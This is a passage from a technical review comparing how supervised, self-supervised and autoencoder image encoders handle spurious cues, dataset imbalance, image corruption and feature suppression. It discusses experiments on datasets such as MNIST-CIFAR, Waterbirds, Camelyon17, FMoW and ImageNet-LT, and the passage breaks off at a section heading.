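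The digit separated the training classes almost perfectly, whereas the photograph would have given about 86% accuracy. A head that minimises its error on the biased data will therefore put most of its weight on the digit.

A refitted head predicted the digit from the self-supervised encoders' features with 99.8% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the supervised encoder. This is evidence against the version of the robustness claim in which self-supervised features contain less information about the spurious cue. It supports the version in which they also contain more core cues.

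How much an encoder learns about the harder cue depends on the task. Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, trained self-supervised ResNets on the original pairing of cars and trucks, which look more alike than cars and planes. When the digits were randomised during classifier training, the classifier identified the photograph 64% of the time, compared with 72.6% for an encoder trained on the photographs alone. Including the digits in pre-training therefore removed about two-fifths of the gain over guessing that the photographs alone gave. Farndale and colleagues conclude that self-supervised methods can themselves learn shortcuts. They add that a classifier fitted to biased data can still learn shortcuts, however the encoder was pre-trained.

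### Coloured shapes

CdSprites contains computer-drawn ovals, hearts and squares. In the most biased version, the ovals are purple, the hearts cyan and the squares white, so colour alone identifies the shape. In the OOD data, any shape can have any colour. For this dataset, Shi and colleagues left recolouring out of the alterations because they wanted to test whether the features contained colour as well as shape.

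All the encoders kept the colour almost perfectly. For shape, a refitted head reached 82.7% on the self-supervised features, 52.5% on the autoencoders' and 44.0% on the supervised ones. The head bias was 49.3, 19.1 and 10.7 points respectively. Subtracting it gives the accuracy with the ordinary head:

- self-supervised: 82.7 − 49.3 = 33.4%
- autoencoders: 52.5 − 19.1 = 33.4%
- supervised: 44.0 − 10.7 = 33.3%

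With three shapes, random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Every classifier again fails with the ordinary head, and the encoders differ only in what a better head can recover from them.

Individual methods varied widely around the average. After refitting, BYOL reached 91.1% and SimCLR 87.8%, but SimSiam only 69.2%. The autoencoders did much worse than on MNIST-CIFAR, even though they too have an input-driven objective. A network can encode a shape well enough to reconstruct it without encoding it in a form that a linear head can use.

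### When the easy cue is not perfect

The supervised encoder lost information about shape only when colour predicted shape without exception. When Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker correlations, up to a coefficient of 0.75, a refitted head identified the shape perfectly from both supervised and self-supervised features. Accuracy with the autoencoders stayed near 50% at every correlation level.

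Kirichenko and colleagues found the same limit using images that combine digits with CIFAR photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted head could classify the photograph from a supervised encoder's features almost as well as if the encoder had trained on photographs alone, but it could not when the digit always agreed. Even then, refitting still worked if the photograph was replaced with something easier, such as another digit or an item of clothing.

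They also made a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. A supervised network trained on it had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The first network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted. However, it started from ImageNet weights, so it may have had useful features for birds before it saw the biased data.

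A few exceptions make such a difference because they keep the loss high. If the digit is wrong in 1% of 100,000 images, a classifier that relies on it gets 1,000 of them wrong, and each error produces a large gradient that pushes the classifier towards using the photograph. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the list of its exceptions. With ten exceptions in 1,000 images, a simple rule and its list may be the shortest description. With 1,000 exceptions in 100,000 images, a more complicated rule that also uses the photograph may give a shorter description overall. If there are no exceptions, more data of the same kind never makes the longer rule worthwhile.

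Even with a strong shortcut available, a supervised encoder learns whatever part of the harder cue the labels require. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023), one digit accompanied both cars and cats, and another both trucks and dogs. The digit narrowed the label down to two options, and the network needed the photograph to choose between a vehicle and an animal. On test images that paired digits and photographs at random, its four-class accuracy was only 49.2%, but it distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time. It typically mistook a dog with the first digit for a cat. Refitting the head raised the four-class accuracy to 68.1%, still well below the 87.8% of a network trained on the photographs alone, which suggests that the encoder had learned much less about telling cars from trucks and cats from dogs than about telling vehicles from animals.

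Noise in the labels can also lead a supervised encoder to neglect the core cue. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a two-layer linear network that predicts a number from a core and a spurious cue. Let η_c² be the variance of the noise in the relation between the core cue and the label, and η_s² the same for the spurious cue. The share of the weight that minimises the training loss and goes to the core cue is

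α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

α is 0.8 when the spurious cue is four times as noisy as the core cue, and 0.2 when the core cue is four times as noisy as the spurious one. In the second case, a refitted head has to amplify the noise along with the weak signal.

Ye and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by flipping labels, which makes the bird a less reliable guide to the label than the background. With 10% of the labels flipped, worst-group accuracy after refitting the head, with groups defined by background alone, fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. When they first froze a quarter of the features, chosen without the bird labels, it fell only to 92.4%. This supports the idea that features learned independently of the task's labels can preserve a cue that appears less reliable in those labels than it really is. The experiment did not test self-supervised pre-training, because the frozen features came from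 a network trained on ImageNet labels.

Labels do not always produce encoders that learn only one cue. Yunis trained a series of supervised networks on MNIST-CIFAR and prevented each new network from using the strongest directions in the weights of the earlier ones. Later networks learned more about the photographs from the same images and labels. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, the non-linear step between a network's layers, can also change which half of a combined image a supervised network learns. The target-driven argument therefore describes how standard networks behave under standard training.

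### Hospitals and satellite images

The original Camelyon17 and FMoW datasets have distribution shifts but no second cue deliberately made to predict the label perfectly. In Camelyon17, the training images come from three hospitals and the OOD test images from a new one. In FMoW, models identify 62 kinds of site in satellite images, such as airports, dams and crop fields. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

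For the CS versions, Shi and colleagues selected training images so that benign tissue came only from the first two hospitals and malignant tissue only from the third. In FMoW-CS, dams came only from Africa, for example, and wind farms only from Asia. They also made intermediate versions with a correlation of 0.5. The table gives OOD accuracy with the refitted head, followed by the accuracy with the ordinary head (R − b):

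| Training data | Supervised, refitted | Self-supervised, refitted | Autoencoders, refitted | Supervised, ordinary | Self-supervised, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 86.8% | 89.8% | 86.9% | 79.4% | 81.0% |
| Camelyon17-CS, 0.5 | 81.5% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 78.1% | 77.8% |
| Camelyon17-CS, 1 | 73.4% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 67.5% | 76.8% |
| FMoW | 35.6% | 29.6% | 22.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| FMoW-CS, 0.5 | 32.3% | 30.0% | 20.5% | 26.3% | 23.3% |
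| FMoW-CS, 1 | 25.7% | 26.9% | 18.3% | 20.4% | 19.7% |

On the original Camelyon17, the self-supervised encoders lead by three points on average. Most of that lead comes from SimCLR, which scores 92.7%, while SimSiam scores 86.7%, within a tenth of a point of supervised training. Results on Camelyon17 also vary unusually widely, so a three-point lead is weak evidence. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital, and that averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the variation.

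On the original FMoW, supervised training beats self-supervised training by six points with the refitted head and by more than six with the ordinary one. Shi and colleagues call the self-supervised result competitive for encoders trained without labels. That may be so, but the result does not fit their abstract's general claim that unsupervised representations generalise better under realistic shifts.

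As the correlation rises, supervised training does worse relative to self-supervised training on both datasets, as the hypothesis predicts. At full correlation, the self-supervised encoders lead by 7.5 points on Camelyon17-CS and 1.2 on FMoW-CS. (The paper's text gives these leads as 10 and 2 points, but its tables give the smaller figures.) The Camelyon17-CS lead is the study's best evidence from real images, but it is somewhat uncertain because the supervised result varied by about six points between runs and BYOL, at 74.8%, barely beat supervised training. The autoencoders did better than either group. The FMoW-CS lead is small, and with the ordinary head supervised training is ahead by 0.7 points.

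On the artificial MNIST-CIFAR data, a new head could recover nothing from the supervised encoder. On the original Camelyon17 and FMoW, refitting the head helped the supervised encoder about as much as the self-supervised ones, by roughly seven to nine points in each case. Real hospitals and regions do not provide a shortcut so complete that a supervised encoder can ignore everything else.

### A small drop from a low start

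Shi and colleagues rely on shift sensitivity as well as accuracy. On FMoW it seems to favour self-supervision heavily, with a loss of 9.1 points against 37.7 for supervised training. But the two began from very different scores:

| Training data | Supervised: I → R | Supervised: s | Self-supervised: I → R | Self-supervised: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 73.3% → 35.6% | 37.7 | 38.7% → 29.6% | 9.1 |
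| FMoW-CS, 0.5 | 57.4% → 32.3% | 25.1 | 38.2% → 30.0% | 8.2 |
| FMoW-CS, 1 | 38.0% → 25.7% | 12.3 | 36.2% → 26.9% | 9.3 |

An encoder that starts at 38.7% accuracy would have to fall to 1% to lose 37.7 points, and a classifier that always guessed would have a sensitivity of zero. The low start does not explain the whole difference, because the supervised encoder lost about half of its initial accuracy and the self-supervised encoders lost about a quarter. The supervised encoder was still more accurate than the self-supervised ones on the new images.

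As the correlation in the training data rose, the supervised encoders' sensitivity fell from 37.7 to 12.3, nominally an improvement, even though their accuracy on the OOD images also fell, from 35.6% to 25.7%. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity mainly to lower in-distribution accuracy, which fell because they had removed part of the dataset. The comparison between the two kinds of encoder is fairer at full correlation, where they happen to have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. There, the self-supervised encoders lose three points less on the OOD images and finish 1.2 points ahead.

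The supervised starting score of 73.3% may be too high. FMoW includes images of the same place from different years, and *WILDS* keeps each place within a single official split for that reason. Shi and colleagues used a tenth of the official training split as their in-distribution test set. If they chose that tenth image by image, the same airport could appear in both the training and test sets, and a network could score well by recognising the place. That would inflate the supervised drop without making the encoder any worse on new images.

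There is an established way to allow for different starting points. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, first fit a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy under shift from its accuracy on ordinary test data. A model's effective robustness is then its accuracy under shift minus the prediction:

effective robustness = O − β(I)

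A positive value means the model does better than others with the same ordinary accuracy. Shi and colleagues use the same name for the plain drop, I − O, and attribute it to Taori and colleagues, but the plain drop leaves out the comparison with β. Taori and colleagues introduced this baseline because ordinary accuracy confounds comparisons of robustness.

FMoW would suit this method well. *Accuracy on the Line* found that in-distribution accuracy almost completely determined OOD accuracy across 162 models (R² = 0.98), and that training for less time or on fewer images moved a model along the same line. Researchers could therefore compare a self-supervised encoder at 38.7% with a supervised one whose training they stopped at 38.7%. But they would need to fit the line on the same training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reused FMoW-CS and found that models with higher in-distribution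 accuracy did worse on the OOD images when the labels contained errors and the networks had memorised them.

### Data for the refitted head

The 86.1% on MNIST-CIFAR depends on labelled images in which digit and photograph are no longer correlated. Without them, a user gets 51.3%. Shi and colleagues recommend the refitted head for comparing encoders, which is reasonable, but using it to predict how a deployed classifier will perform assumes that someone has already collected data from the new conditions. Shi and colleagues also cite the refitted head to explain why Robinson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about contrastive learning and shortcuts in 2021.

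That assumption is demanding for Camelyon17. The refitted head learned from a tenth of the test hospital's images, or about 8,500 labelled patches, and a developer who had those could also train on them in other ways. The patches both break a correlation and expose the head to the new hospital's tissue, so the head bias on Camelyon17 combines unlearning a shortcut with adjusting to a new stain. Only the first effect is present on MNIST-CIFAR, where the digits and photographs stay the same. Even after the head is refitted, the features may still encode the hospital, as they do in current encoders, and a head fitted later on biased data can pick it up again.

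### Small networks and short training

The MNIST-CIFAR encoders were convolutional networks with only a few layers, trained on images of 64 by 32 pixels. Shi and colleagues chose the width of each by a search, which gave the supervised network 16 channels in its first layer and SimSiam's network 128. The supervised encoder's small size is unlikely to explain why it lost information about the photograph, because the much larger networks of Shah and colleagues did not use the photograph either. On CdSprites the supervised network was the wider one, and it still lost information about the shape. It is less certain that large self-supervised networks would keep the harder cue as well as these small ones did. Shi and colleagues did not test vision transformers, DINO or the masked autoencoder.

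For the hospital and satellite images, all eight algorithms used a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network of ordinary size. They kept the settings WILDS had chosen for supervised training, with batches of 32 images and 10 passes through the data on Camelyon17 and 60 on FMoW. With batches this small, SimCLR had only 62 negatives for each pair of views, compared with 8,190 in its original version. The self-supervised encoders' low starting score on FMoW may reflect these training settings as much as the absence of labels.

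## Pre-training on unbalanced or corrupted images

Shi and colleagues varied which cues went with the label. Two other studies instead made some classes rare in the pre-training data or corrupted the images, and compared how much performance encoders lost when pre-trained with and without labels.

Photographs collected from the web usually follow a long-tailed distribution, with a few common classes and many rare ones. ImageNet is unusual because its classes are nearly balanced. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse an encoder performs when its pre-training images are long-tailed.

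### Balanced and long-tailed ImageNet

ImageNet-LT is a long-tailed subset of 115,846 ImageNet photographs, with 1,280 in the most common class and 5 in the rarest. Liu and colleagues drew a balanced subset of the same size, so that only the class proportions differed, and made smaller versions of both. They trained two ResNet-50s on each dataset, one with labels and one with MoCo v2, the predecessor of MoCo v3.

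For the in-domain test, they fitted a linear probe on the full labelled ImageNet training set. The head therefore never saw unbalanced data, and any loss came from the encoder. For the out-of-domain test, they fine-tuned the network separately on birds, cars, aircraft and pets, and averaged the four accuracies. "Out-of-domain" here means a new labelled task, not a shift between training and test images. The table gives accuracy after balanced and then after long-tailed pre-training:

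| Pre-training images | Labels, in-domain | MoCo v2, in-domain | Labels, new tasks | MoCo v2, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 54.3 → 52.9% | 50.4 → 49.5% | 76.6 → 75.5% | 80.3 → 80.2% |
| 87,000 | 51.6 → 49.6% | 43.5 → 43.2% | 74.7 → 73.3% | 79.8 → 80.1% |
| 58,000 | 46.1 → 44.0% | 40.9 → 39.5% | 71.9 → 70.4% | 79.7 → 79.5% |
| 29,000 | 40.5 → 37.3% | 37.0 → 36.6% | 67.4 → 65.8% | 77.4 → 77.8% |
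| 14,000 | 26.3 → 24.9% | 30.8 → 30.5% | 59.1 → 57.8% | 77.0 → 77.3% |

The label-trained encoder lost more at every size, but never more than 3.2 points. On the new tasks, MoCo v2 lost almost nothing and SimSiam lost at most half a point. The paper's error estimates cover repeated evaluations but not repeated pre-training, so the half-point difference in the first in-domain comparison means little by itself, and the agreement across all five sizes is better evidence.

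The number of images mattered much more than their balance. Cutting the balanced set to an eighth of its size lowered the label-trained encoder's score on the new tasks by 17.5 points and MoCo v2's by only 3.3. MoCo v2 also lost less from imbalance, but the label-trained encoder still did better in-domain at every size except the smallest.

Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern with their own balanced subset in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022). Moving from that subset to ImageNet-LT lowered the label-trained encoder's score from 46.4% to 44.9% and MoCo v2's from 32.4% to 32.1%. On classes with fewer than 20 images, the label-trained encoder fell from 44.9% to 41.0%, while MoCo v2 rose slightly, from 30.6% to 31.0%, but was still ten points behind.

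### Features that the labels do not need

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the features the encoder learns from the common classes. It has to reuse these for a rare class, because five photographs are too few to learn new ones. Supervised training learns only the features that separate the common classes from each other. Self-supervised training also captures other ways the common images vary, and some of those features happen to help with rare classes or new tasks. This is close to the input-driven argument of Shi and colleagues, except that here the extra features do not predict the common labels.

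They prove a version of this for a toy problem with three classes. Each image is a list of d numbers:

- class 1 (common): x = e₁ − qτe₂ + ρξ
- class 2 (common): x = −e₁ − qτe₂ + ρξ
- class 3 (rare): x = e₂ + ρξ

Here e₁ and e₂ are two perpendicular directions, which can be taken as the first two numbers in the list. The value of q is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ξ is random noise in all d numbers. The theorem sets τ to d^(1/5) and ρ to d^(−1/5). If d is 100,000, then τ is 10 and ρ is 0.1. Without the noise, the first two numbers are:

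| Class | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (common) | 1 | 0 or −10 |
| 2 (common) | −1 | 0 or −10 |
| 3 (rare) | 0 | 1 |

The second number identifies the rare class but does nothing to separate class 1 from class 2.

Supervised training in this model finds the smallest weights that separate all the training images by a fixed margin. The first number separates the common classes. To recognise the rare class, the network could put a weight of 1 on the second number, which would add 1 to the squared size of the weights. It could also memorise the noise in the rare training images. The theorem allows at most d^(1/5) of these images, here ten. Each image's noise has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 and is almost perpendicular to the noise in the others. Adding up the ten noise vectors and dividing by 1,000 therefore gives weights that score every rare training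 image at about 1. Their squared size is only 10 × 1,000 / 1,000², or 0.01. Because this is a hundred times smaller than the squared weight needed on the second number, the network barely uses that number. A new rare image has different noise, so it scores about 0.

Self-supervised training in the model keeps the directions in which the images have the largest mean square. The mean square is about 50 for the second number, because that number is −10 in half the common images. It is about 1 for the first number and 0.01 for each of the others. An encoder with three features therefore keeps both useful directions without using labels.

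The theorem assumes that supervised training uses a two-layer linear network, while self-supervised training uses a single linear layer and matches two noisy copies of each image. Both have at least three features, and the number of common images is large (polynomial in d). Then, with probability at least 1 − O(e^(−d^(1/10))), the squared weights that the supervised features place on e₂ add up to at most O(d^(−1/10)), which approaches zero as d grows. The part of e₂ that the self-supervised features can represent has length at least 1 − O(d^(−1/5)), which approaches one.

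The result depends on how much the common images vary along e₂. If τ were zero, the second number would have a mean square of about 0.01, the same as the noise, and nothing in self-supervised training would favour keeping it. The encoder keeps this number because it varies, whether or not it is useful later, so it would also keep a background that varied as much. The theorem therefore supports the claim that self-supervised encoders learn richer features, but not the claim that they discard spurious cues.

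### A test with half-images

To test the explanation on photographs, Liu and colleagues built images from two halves. Five common classes had 5,000 images each. The left half of each image showed an object from one of five CIFAR-10 classes and determined the label, while the right half came from a random CIFAR-10 image. Five rare classes had only ten images each, with a blank left half and the labelled object on the right. To recognise the rare classes, an encoder had to learn from the right halves of the common images, which did not affect those images' labels.

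They pre-trained one ResNet-50 on these images with labels and another with SimCLR, then fitted linear probes on 25,000 images of the rare classes. SimCLR's features gave 70.1% accuracy and the supervised features 44.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. Supervised training on the 50 rare images alone gave 36.5%, about the same as an untrained encoder. Heat maps of the features showed that the supervised network responded mostly to the left half of the image, while the SimCLR network responded to both halves.

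The gap is large, but the design favours SimCLR, which could learn about objects from the rare classes through unlabelled examples. A random CIFAR-10 image shows such an object about half the time, so roughly 12,500 of the common images contained one on the right. The experiment confirms that labels can lead an encoder to ignore part of an image, but it is weaker evidence that features of one kind of object transfer to another.

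The setup also contains no spurious cue. The right half of a common image does not predict its label, and the head learns from balanced data. Waterbirds has rare images too, but the network learns a misleading pairing of bird and background from the common ones. Balancing classes does not remove such a pairing, and resampling the groups during pre-training is a separate intervention.

### Damage after pre-training

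Zhong and colleagues damaged images in several ways, in either the pre-training data or the data for a later task. Gamma distortion replaces a pixel value x, between 0 and 255, with 255 × (x/255)^γ. With γ = 0.2, a dark value of 64 becomes 193, and with γ = 5, it becomes 0. Global shuffling cuts the image into square patches and rearranges them. Local shuffling leaves the patches in place but scrambles the pixels inside each one. The scrambling order is random but the same for every image in the dataset.

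They measured the drop as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. They use "contrastive" broadly, to include methods without negatives, such as BYOL and DINO. The masked autoencoder appears in only one of the experiments, so the title of the version they presented at an ICML workshop, *Is Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning More Robust than Supervised Learning?*, describes the study's scope better.

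When Zhong and colleagues pre-trained encoders on clean ImageNet and corrupted only the downstream data, the contrastive encoders usually lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the label-trained ones. They froze each encoder and classified an image by a vote among the labelled images with the most similar features. Across five datasets, two label-trained ResNet-50s lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy on average, while nine contrastive ones lost between 32.8% and 36.5%. The contrastive encoders lost less partly because they were less accurate on clean images to begin with. On the dataset of car models, the first label-trained network lost 51.2% of its accuracy and the contrastive encoder BYOL lost 42.9%, but their average accuracy on the corrupted images was similar, at 13.1% and 12.8%. On the other four datasets, BYOL was more accurate on corrupted images, by less than three percentage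 points.

The results for vision transformers on CIFAR-10 were:

| Encoder | Original accuracy | Average accuracy after damage | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised | 94.2% | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| DeiT, supervised | 95.4% | 71.5% | 25.0% |
| DINO | 96.7% | 76.5% | 20.9% |
| MoCo v3 | 96.2% | 74.1% | 22.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | 77.1% | 61.6% | 20.0% |

DINO and MoCo v3 did best in absolute terms. The masked autoencoder had the smallest relative drop but the lowest accuracy. DeiT differed more from the other supervised transformer than from either contrastive encoder, so the training recipe may matter as much as the labels.

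Zhong and colleagues suggest that contrastive features survive damage because they are more spread out than supervised ones. Supervised training pulls all images of a class together, which can erase differences within the class. To test this, they added a small reward for spread-out features to the supervised training of a ResNet-18. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed at 94.2%, while accuracy under three kinds of damage rose by 1.6, 4.4 and 4.6 points. Networks trained on labels can therefore gain some of the contrastive advantage.

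### Damage during pre-training

The order reversed when the pre-training images themselves were scrambled or distorted. Pre-training and testing on damaged CIFAR-10 images cost a label-trained ResNet-18 an average of 16.7% of its accuracy, and four contrastive methods between 20.3% and 25.2%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet the difference was larger. MoCo v2 lost 28.0% on average over eight kinds of damage, and 58.4% in the worst case. The label-trained network lost 24.5% in the worst case and 11.0% on average. (The paper prints 6.65%, but its eight figures average 11.0%.)

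The reason seems to be how contrastive methods make their views. An encoder can match two crops of a photograph because both come from one coherent scene. If the photograph's patches are already shuffled, each crop contains a different jumble of patches. Supervised training does not need crops, because the label remains correct however the image looks.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by cropping and recolouring the clean images before scrambling them, instead of after. MoCo v2's average loss over four kinds of shuffling fell from 22.9% to 6.0%, compared with a loss of 7.8% for the label-trained network in the same order. This is good evidence for their explanation, but it isn't a remedy, because it requires access to the clean images, which could then be used for training directly.

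With a small vision transformer, the difference nearly disappeared. Shuffling lowered performance by 16.3% for MoCo v3 and 14.4% for supervised training, while a strong gamma distortion lowered it by 18.1% and 22.0%, respectively. Zhong and colleagues suspect that transformers are more robust because they already process images as patches and can learn where each patch belongs.

MoCo v2 lost less accuracy than supervised training when computer-generated images replaced the real CIFAR-10 training images. Its accuracy on real test images fell from 82.6% to 82.2%, while that of supervised training fell from 87.8% to 80.0%. The drop for MoCo v2 is larger in the paper's text than in its table, but still much smaller than the drop for supervised training. The generator made each image for a specified class, so an image that did not match its class would have given supervised training a wrong label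 but would not have affected MoCo v2.

This damage does not depend on the image's class, so it cannot act as a spurious cue. The experiments show which information each method needs and how useful its features remain without it, but not whether an encoder would rely more on a bird than on its background.

More recent self-supervised methods still perform worse when trained on damaged images. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-B with the DINOv2 method on ImageNet with added noise. Linear-probe accuracy fell from 79.0% on clean images to 70.7% with moderate noise and 51.0% with extreme noise. Part of that loss came from noise in the test images, since the encoder trained on extreme noise reached 61.6% on clean ones. With moderate noise on a smaller dataset, longer training reduced the loss from 18.7 points to 9.8. Lu and colleagues did not train a supervised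 network for comparison, so they did not test the supervised advantage that Zhong and colleagues found.

### Imbalance in transformers and in batches

Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. In *Learning Imbalanced Data with Vision Transformers*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained ViT-B networks on balanced and long-tailed versions of ImageNet. Accuracy was lower on the long-tailed version, falling from 67.2% to 48.4% for DeiT III, a supervised recipe, and from 69.2% to 54.5% for a masked autoencoder. These losses are much larger than those in Liu and colleagues' study because the labelled training that followed pre-training was also long-tailed. Xu and colleagues also report that masked pre-training on long-tailed images transferred to other tasks about as well as pre-training on a similar number of balanced images. These results extend Liu and colleagues' finding to transformers,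 at least for reconstruction methods.

Contrastive methods are less robust to imbalance. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) still treats it as a problem for SimCLR. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) kept ImageNet balanced overall but changed the mix of classes in each training batch. An ordinary batch drew on 960 classes, while a skewed batch drew on only eight for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg, which also match views. Skewed batches lowered ImageNet accuracy by 11.2 points for SimCLR and 17.7 for each of the other two, but by only 0.1 for the masked autoencoder.

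Assran and colleagues trace this to a bias in SimCLR, MSN and VICReg towards features that divide the images in a batch into groups of roughly equal size. Features related to class can do that when a batch has 960 classes, but with only two classes the encoder has to separate the images in other ways, and its features came to reflect pose and texture more than the kind of object. The long-tailed batches of Liu and colleagues were far less unbalanced, because even the most common class makes up only 1.1% of ImageNet-LT. Their finding of small losses may not apply to data in which a few classes fill most of each batch.

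The same preference for equal groups can make a method discard a plainly visible cue. Assran and colleagues placed a handwritten digit in the corner of grey CIFAR-10 images, with some digits much more common than others. A variant of MSN with the usual preference discarded the digit, and images with similar features showed different digits. When they changed the preference to groups as unequal as the digit frequencies, the method kept the digit.

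## How contrastive training can drop useful features

Contrastive training can make an encoder drop a useful, plainly visible feature even when the training data are balanced. This is called feature suppression, and it happens because another feature already satisfies the training objective. Any property that both views of an image share and that varies between images can lower the InfoNCE loss, whether or not it is useful for later tasks.

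### A code that replaces the picture

Suppose a program stamps every photograph with a random 20-bit code, and both views of a photograph carry the same code. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible codes. In a batch of 4,096, an average of about 0.004 other photographs share a given photograph's code (4,095 divided by 1,048,576). An encoder that read only the code could therefore tell almost every photograph from the rest.

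With the settings of MoCo v3 (a temperature of 0.2 and vectors of 256 numbers), an encoder that spreads the codes evenly over all directions has a loss of about 3.40, because the positive key has a similarity of 1 and the negatives average about 0. An encoder that gives every photograph the same vector has a loss of 8.32. If the encoder also used the picture, it would do better only on the rare photographs whose codes match, and the average loss would fall by about 0.0001. With an 8-bit code, about 16 other photographs in the batch would share each photograph's code, and using the picture could lower the loss by about 0.4.

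Chen, Luo and Li ran a very similar experiment in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020; conference version 2021). They added channels to each image, next to red, green and blue, and stored a random number in them as bits. The usual alterations changed only the colour channels, so both views kept the same number. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced linear-probe accuracy to the level of an encoder that ignores the colour channels completely. Accuracy also fell quickly on handwritten digits and ImageNet.

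Other contrastive losses, other batch sizes and MoCo's store of extra negatives did not prevent the damage. A lower temperature helped slightly, but it also lowered accuracy when there were no added bits. Larger batches are impractical because each added bit doubles the number of codes, so the batch has to double too. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

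The added bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the image as well as the bits. They did reduce BYOL's performance in preliminary tests, even though BYOL uses no negatives, so the problem is not limited to losses that push images apart.

### Digits that compete with photographs

In a second experiment, Chen, Luo and Li laid nine copies of a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph and varied how many different digit images they used. With only a few digit images, many photographs shared the same one, so the digit did little to distinguish them. As the number grew, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet labels was almost unaffected.

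A third experiment used two digits on an otherwise empty canvas, 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on the small digit:

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
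| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At τ = 0.2, SimCLR ended up barely better than an untrained network on the small digit, while its accuracy on the large one stayed near 99%. SimCLR did poorly on the small digit because the large one dominated the image, as a background often does in a photograph of a bird. The number of objects was not the cause, since SimCLR still reached about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size.

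In these experiments, networks trained with labels kept the harder feature and those trained without labels lost it, the reverse of what Shi and colleagues found with MNIST-CIFAR. The digits laid over ImageNet images were unrelated to the object classes, so using them did not help a supervised network predict the labels, whereas the digits in MNIST-CIFAR predicted the label perfectly. Training with labels therefore protects a harder feature from an easy cue only when that cue does not predict the labels.

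### Why the lowest loss is no guarantee

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss and still suppress a feature, so suppression does not always mean that training was incomplete. They model an image as a combination of independent features, such as colour, shape and texture. They define an encoder as suppressing shape if its output vectors have the same distribution for every shape, and as distinguishing shape if different shapes produce vectors in separate regions.

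With infinitely many negatives, and leaving out a constant, the InfoNCE loss becomes a sum of two terms:

L = E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² / 2τ + E log E exp( f(x⁺)·f(x⁻)/τ )

Here f is the encoder, x and x⁺ are two views of one image, x⁻ is a view of another image, and E is an average. The first term, alignment, is zero when f maps both views to the same vector. The second, uniformity, is smallest when the vectors cover the sphere of possible outputs evenly.

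The theorem assumes that each feature is evenly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the output, and that the alterations never turn two different images into the same one. Under these assumptions, for any feature, an encoder can minimise the loss whether it suppresses or distinguishes that feature.

The proof constructs two optimal encoders, one that outputs only the colour of an image and one that outputs only its shape. Each image has a single colour, so the colour encoder gives the same output for both views and the alignment term is zero. Its outputs cover the sphere evenly, so the uniformity term is as small as it can be. The colour encoder is therefore optimal, even though its output contains no information about shape. The shape encoder is optimal for the same reason.

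Real features rarely meet these assumptions. For example, ten colours cannot cover a sphere evenly, so an encoder could lower the loss further by using shape as well. The theorem also applies only to the vectors that enter the loss. In SimCLR, these come from the projection head, which users discard after pre-training, and the features before it may contain more information.

The theorem also does not determine which of the optimal encoders training will find. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues address this with a theory of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple solutions. They conclude that easy features unrelated to the class can suppress harder features that are relevant to it.

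Robinson and colleagues also tested whether a lower loss goes with better features. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that each show one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, and another seven on STL-digits, a set of photographs with copies of a handwritten digit on top. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising colours and digits, but worse at recognising shapes, textures and the photographed objects.

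### The trade-off with harder negatives

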